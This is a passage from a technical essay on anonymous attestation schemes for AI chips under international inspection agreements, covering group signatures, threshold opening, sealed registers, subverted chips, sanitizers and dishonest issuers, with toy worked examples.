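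3. The key-holder divides 2 by 4 and gets 12, because 12 · 4 leaves 2.

For its next signature the chip might pick 5 and send (9, 13), which also decrypts to 12. A customer without the opening key can't tell that the two pairs contain the same identity.

This design hides a chip better than DAA or EPID in one respect. In those schemes, a chip's leaked secret exposes its past signatures, whereas *Foundations of Group Signatures* requires that signatures stay anonymous even if an attacker has every member's secret key. It also requires that members who pool their keys can't produce a signature that the opening key would attribute to anyone else, even if they have stolen that key. A leak of the opening key would expose customers' chips, but it wouldn't help an owner frame another owner's chip.

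Rival states would not want any one of them to hold the opening key, so they can split it among five states such that using it takes any three of them. In the toy example, they hide the key in the formula 6 + x + x², keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. State 1 receives the value for x = 1, which is 8, and states 2 to 5 receive 1, 7, 4 and 3.

To open the signature, states 1, 2 and 3 each raise 16 to the power of their share, which gives 12, 16 and 18. Anyone can combine the results as 12^3 · 18 / 16^3, which gives 4, the same number the single key-holder computed before. (The exponents come from the rule for recovering a quadratic formula from three points: 3 × 8 − 3 × 1 + 7 is 28, which wraps round to 6.) No state learns the key. Even two states together can't learn anything about it from their shares, because every possible key fits some quadratic formula through their two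 points. The states would also have to generate the key together, since anyone who dealt out the shares would know it.

Ghadafi's *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures* gives a scheme in which the key-holders don't need to interact with each other. The basic version requires all of them to take part, but it can easily be extended to require only a threshold number.

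Choosing the threshold is a political problem with no mathematical solution, because any threshold that stops a bloc of states from opening signatures alone also lets the remaining states stop it from opening any. If three of the five states are allies, a threshold of three lets them identify chips without the other two. A threshold of four prevents this but lets the other two block any identification by refusing together.

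Splitting the key also doesn't limit which signatures the states can open. Brickell and Li rejected opening because a manager could secretly trace any signature, and three states that agreed to do so could secretly trace a customer's signature too.

A scheme by Libert and Joye, in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, comes closer to what an inspection needs. It divides the power to open signatures between an opener and an admitter. The admitter approves a message by releasing a number computed from it, which lets the opener open every signature on that message and no others. In one of their examples, passengers sign the date and time to enter a metro, and the police need to know who used a line during a certain interval.

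For an inspection, all the chips could sign the same message, consisting of the inspection's name and a fresh nonce. The admitter would approve that message but never a customer's message. It could give its approval before the chips signed, when no state yet knew whether the result would embarrass it. The opener could then identify all the signers without further help, whereas a plain threshold scheme needs three states to cooperate on each of 10,000 signatures.

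Signatures in this scheme take 68 kilobytes each for a group of a million members, or 680 megabytes for the data centre, which is manageable for an occasional inspection. However, customers would receive signatures of the same size, more than 250 times as long as a basic EPID signature. The chips must also all sign the same message, so a chip can't include its own firmware measurements or a count of its work.

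Libert and Joye contrast their scheme with traceable signatures, in which the authority releases a number that lets anyone recognise all of one member's signatures. Traceable signatures would suit the search for a diverted chip. Inspectors who found a chip missing could publish its number, and any customer who later rented that chip would recognise it, while the other chips would stay anonymous.

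### A second key that answers only inspectors

A chip could avoid special cryptography by holding two ordinary keys. It would sign for customers with a key that it shares with other chips, and for inspectors with a key of its own:

1. The inspector signs a request that states the site, an expiry time and a nonce.
2. The operator's management software passes the request to the chip.
3. The chip checks the inspector's signature.
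4. The chip signs the nonce and its identifier with its chip-unique key.

AMD's server chips already have both a key that identifies the chip and one that doesn't, but the operator decides which one a customer may use. If the chip itself checked who may use each key, customers couldn't obtain an identifying signature even if the operator were careless.

The inspector gets everything today's identifying attestation offers, including the ability to call randomly chosen chips from a registry. The shared key is still vulnerable to theft, so a chip could instead use EPID for customers and keep the chip-unique key for inspections.

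### An intermediary that removes the identifier

Chips that have only an identifying key, such as Nvidia's GPUs, could be hidden behind an intermediary. Brickell (2018), in *Using A Trusted Execution Environment As A Trusted Third Party Providing Privacy*, a patent application for Intel, describes a Privacy CA that runs inside an enclave:

1. The customer's machine creates a temporary key pair, signs the public half with its identifying key, and sends it to the enclave with the verifier's name.
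2. The enclave program checks the signature and looks up the verifier's policy on linking.
3. It issues a certificate for the temporary key. The certificate states the policy but doesn't identify the machine.
4. The machine signs its attestation with the temporary key.

The enclave addresses the old complaint that the company running a Privacy CA could reveal which machine was behind each certificate. The program's code is public, and the enclave attests that it is running that code. The program's storage keys depend on a hash of the code, so an administrator who alters the program loses access to the earlier version's records.

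The linking policy can differ for each verifier. One option adds a pseudonym to the certificate that the verifier receives. The program computes this pseudonym from the verifier's name, the machine's own certificate and a secret number, which has the same effect as a tag on a named base. An inspector could use this policy to count chips, while customers received certificates without pseudonyms.

Another option lets the program trace a certificate to the machine. The certificate contains the machine's identity, encrypted with a key that only the program has. Before the program reveals a link, it must notify a group of auditors, say five, and receive acknowledgements from a minimum number of them, say three. The auditors then tell the user. In Brickell's design the auditors make tracing visible but don't approve it, though enough of them could presumably block a link by withholding acknowledgements.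 In an AI agreement, the auditors could be states.

Brickell also describes a version in which the enclave issues group signature keys and needs the auditors' acknowledgement before it can open a signature. If enough auditors are honest, this requirement answers Brickell and Li's objection that signatures are opened in secret.

The larger risk is that an attacker reads the enclave's contents, as Foreshadow allowed with SGX enclaves. The attacker could then identify the chip behind every traceable certificate and issue certificates for chips that don't exist. For reliability, Brickell suggests running several copies of the program with the same keys, which gives an attacker more places to steal the keys from.

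### A sealed register

An owner might be willing to let inspectors identify chips but not to give them a complete list of serial numbers and locations. States have a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) noted that most states were reluctant to declare their inventories, and looked for ways to encourage them to take early steps.

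In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) proposed that a state commit to its whole declaration at the start but reveal the sensitive parts in stages, as inspections and diplomacy progress. They applied the idea to North Korea's possible denuclearisation and thought it would suit any agreement that requires states to share sensitive information. The approach is still being developed for weapons. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) present a protocol for exchanging warhead data, including data on the shorter-range weapons that past treaties left out.

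Hashes are enough to build such a register for chips. For each chip, the owner records the public key, serial number and location, adds a long random number, and gives the inspector a hash of the whole entry. For 10,000 chips, the inspector receives 10,000 hashes and can't read the entries behind them. To open an entry, the owner reveals its contents and the random number, and the inspector checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, the inspector could hash every plausible entry and look for matches.

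The inspector then picks 300 entries, enough for a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the chips are missing. The owner opens those entries, and each chip signs a challenge with its chip-unique key. The other 9,700 entries stay sealed. But if the inspector picked a new sample of 300 every month, they would have identified about 31% of the chips after a year and 84% after five years.

A cheating owner could exploit the seals by listing some chips twice. Suppose 100 chips are missing and the owner fills their places with second entries for 100 other chips. Every entry the inspector opens will lead to a real chip, so the inspector will notice a duplicate only if the sample includes both entries for the same chip. The chance of this is only about 9%, compared with a 95% chance of catching the owner if the false entries led to no chip at all.

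Inspection tags would let the inspector detect two entries for the same chip without opening either. If each entry came with the chip's tag under a name reserved for the register, both entries would have the same tag.

The register also helps when inspectors find an undeclared site. The owner can't claim to have declared the chips there unless it can open entries that match them, and it can't add matching entries after the discovery. But a sealed register is no better than an open one at revealing chips the owner left out.

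A register does nothing for customers, so the chips would still need an anonymous way to sign for them. The alternatives compare as follows:

| | Customer learns | Operator learns | Chipmaker learns | Inspector learns | What is already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection tags | That the chip is genuine | The tag of each of its chips | Which chips enrolled | The number of chips, or their identities if the issuer shares its records | DAA, without the signed requests |
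| Opening | That the chip is genuine | Nothing new | Which chips enrolled | The signer of any signature that the key-holders open | The whole scheme |
| Second key | That the chip is genuine | Nothing new | Which chips it certified | The identity of each chip that answers | Chips with both kinds of key |
| Intermediary | That the chip is genuine | Nothing new | Which chips it certified | Whatever links the policy allows | The whole scheme |
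| Sealed register | Nothing | Nothing new | Nothing new | The number of entries, and the identity and location of sampled chips | The escrow, for nuclear declarations |

(The operator already knows which chip is in which server. The table also assumes that the chip follows the rules.)

### A chip that leaks its own identity

A chipmaker or a government could build a chip that breaks the protocol's rules. Faonio, Fiore and colleagues (2022) point out in *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID* that such a chip can produce valid signatures that look innocent but secretly identify it.

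The leak can come from the random number in each signature. An honest chip picks a new random number r each time. A subverted chip could instead compute r by hashing its serial number with the verifier's nonce and a password that its maker knows. The signature looks normal to everyone else, but the maker can try all 10,000 serial numbers to see which one produces it.

Anyone who knows r can also work out the chip's secret, f, and sign in the chip's name. In the earlier Schnorr example, r was 7, the challenge c was 2, and the answer s was 10. Since s = r − cf, the value of 2f is 7 − 10 = −3, or 8 after wrapping round at 11, so f is 4.

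An owner who buys chips from a rival country has good reason to worry that every attestation sent to a customer abroad could reveal to the rival's intelligence agency which chip produced it.

Faonio and colleagues put a second device, called a sanitizer, between the chip and the outside world. It blocks three kinds of leak:

- **Chosen random numbers.** The sanitizer scrambles the proof in every signature with random numbers of its own. The signature stays valid, but whatever the chip hid in its random numbers is gone.
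- **A secret fixed in advance.** A chip could leave the factory with a value of f that the maker already knows. During enrolment, the sanitizer adds a random number to f, so the maker no longer knows the result.
- **A later switch.** The chip could enrol honestly and then sign with a different secret. It must therefore attach an extra proof that it is still using the enrolled secret. The sanitizer checks this proof and removes it before passing the signature on.

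The sanitizer doesn't change the tag, so an inspector could still count chips. It also holds no secrets for an attacker to steal. A company could run it on the gateway between its machines and the internet, or buy it from a manufacturer other than the chip's.

The signatures contain 28 + 2n elements, where n is the number of entries on the revocation list, compared with 8 + 5n for EPID. They are longer than EPID's when the list has six or fewer entries and shorter when it has seven or more. With 200 entries, they contain 428 elements, compared with 1,008 for EPID.

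A dishonest sanitizer can't forge an honest chip's signatures, but it can destroy the chip's anonymity, because it handles each signature last and can hide a message in it. Splitting the sanitizer's job among several parties might reduce this risk, but Faonio and colleagues leave that to future work. The risk is serious for a laptop user who relies on a sanitizer run by someone else. It matters less in a data centre, where the operator already knows which chip each customer is using and could tell anyone.

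The security proof also assumes that an enrolled chip always signs when asked unless somebody has revoked it. Otherwise, a subverted chip could send information through its errors, for example by failing on certain days.

For chips with ordinary keys, a simpler remedy may be to use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message and key, so the chip has no random number to choose. If 10,000 chips shared a key under such a scheme, they would all have to produce the same signature on the same message. ECDSA, which AMD's chips use, allows many valid signatures for each message and key.

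### Reports that describe the customer's work

If a chip's attestation report includes its serial number as well as the usual hash of the software it is running, the report links a customer's job to a particular chip at a particular time. An inspector who had seen the same software elsewhere could recognise the hash and learn where a company was running its models and on how many chips.

For a roll call, the chip can report its identifier, its firmware and the nonce, and leave out the customer's software. The design is harder when the inspector also wants to know how much work each chip has done, because unlinkable reports would let some chips report twice.

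The chips could make two reports. One would identify the chip and contain nothing about its work. The other would give the chip's total operations for the month, with a tag under a name reserved for that month's accounts. If the inspector received 10,000 identities and 10,000 different tags, it would know that it had a total from each chip, but not which total belonged to which chip. The operator would need to collect and shuffle the second set of reports before sending them, since their order of arrival could otherwise link the two sets.

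This protects customers but somewhat weakens the inspection, because the inspector wouldn't know which chip to examine if one total looked suspicious. The inspector could ask for a report naming the chip behind that tag, and the agreement would have to say when the owner may refuse.

### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a chip's secret f from a tag and its base. Brickell warns that this would break DAA and EPID, along with ordinary schemes such as RSA and ECDSA.

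Privacy would be lost retroactively, because anyone who had kept old DAA or EPID signatures could work out the secret behind each one and sort the signatures by chip. Identities encrypted with ElGamal would also become readable. Forgery threatens only later inspections, since a count completed before such computers existed would still be correct.

Designs with simpler cryptography would hold up better against quantum computers. Signatures made with a shared key would still hide the chip, although someone with a quantum computer could forge new ones. Hashes in a sealed register should also stay sealed if they are long enough. The enclave intermediary needs only ordinary signatures and encryption, so its designers could switch to quantum-resistant versions. Brickell proposed it partly for this reason.

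In the 2017 application, Brickell wrote that researchers had not yet found a quantum-resistant replacement for DAA and EPID. They had made progress on related schemes. *Signature Schemes with Efficient Protocols and Dynamic Group Signatures from Lattice Assumptions* (Libert, Ling and colleagues, 2016) presents group signatures based on lattice problems, which no known quantum method solves efficiently.

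If the replacement were the lattice version of EPID that Jeudy and Sanders presented in 2026, 10,000 chips would send the inspector 1.7 gigabytes of signatures with ten entries on the revocation list, and 53 gigabytes with 1,000 entries. A data centre could manage either for an annual inspection, but with 1,000 entries each signature is 5.3 megabytes, which is a lot to send every time a customer wants to check a chip.

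### Who enrols the chips

Every kind of attestation described here depends on the honesty of the issuer, the party that admits chips to the group or certifies their keys. Suppose a country makes its own AI chips and its chipmaker is the issuer. The chipmaker could issue certificates to 6,000 real chips and to 4,000 software imitations. Together they would produce 10,000 different tags or serial numbers, and the inspector would find nothing wrong.

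Opening a signature doesn't solve this, because the issuer may be dishonest. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) studies which guarantees still hold when the issuer or the opener is dishonest. With a dishonest issuer, the usual guarantee is only that each valid signature opens to some identity, not that a member with that identity ever joined properly.

A dishonest opener is also a danger. Krenn and colleagues construct a scheme that meets the standard security definitions but lets the opener create valid signatures that belong to no enrolled member, even when the issuer is honest. A state that held the opening key could use such signatures to claim chips that don't exist. Krenn and colleagues also define three further properties that rule out such attacks, and give a scheme that has them. An agreement should require these properties as well as the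 standard ones.

Rival states could also share enrolment. Each chip would get one certificate from its maker and another from an inspectorate that had watched it come off the production line. When signing, the chip would prove that both certificates contain the same secret, so neither issuer could enrol a nonexistent chip alone. Camenisch uses this kind of proof to tie a TPM's one-time credential to its DAA certificate. Cryptographers have also built group signatures in which several issuers must cooperate to admit each member.

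The chipmaker would still write the firmware, including the part that checks whether a request comes from an inspector. It could add a second public key that lets its own government identify chips too. But an owner who controls the management software would see these requests and could block them.

An inspector could also expose imitation chips by visiting the data centre. After collecting 10,000 tags over the network, the inspector could pick ten and ask to see the chips that had produced them. Each chip, disconnected from the network, would have to produce its tag again and then show that it can do an AI chip's work. If 4,000 of the tags came from software, the chance that all ten belonged to real chips would be 0.6%.
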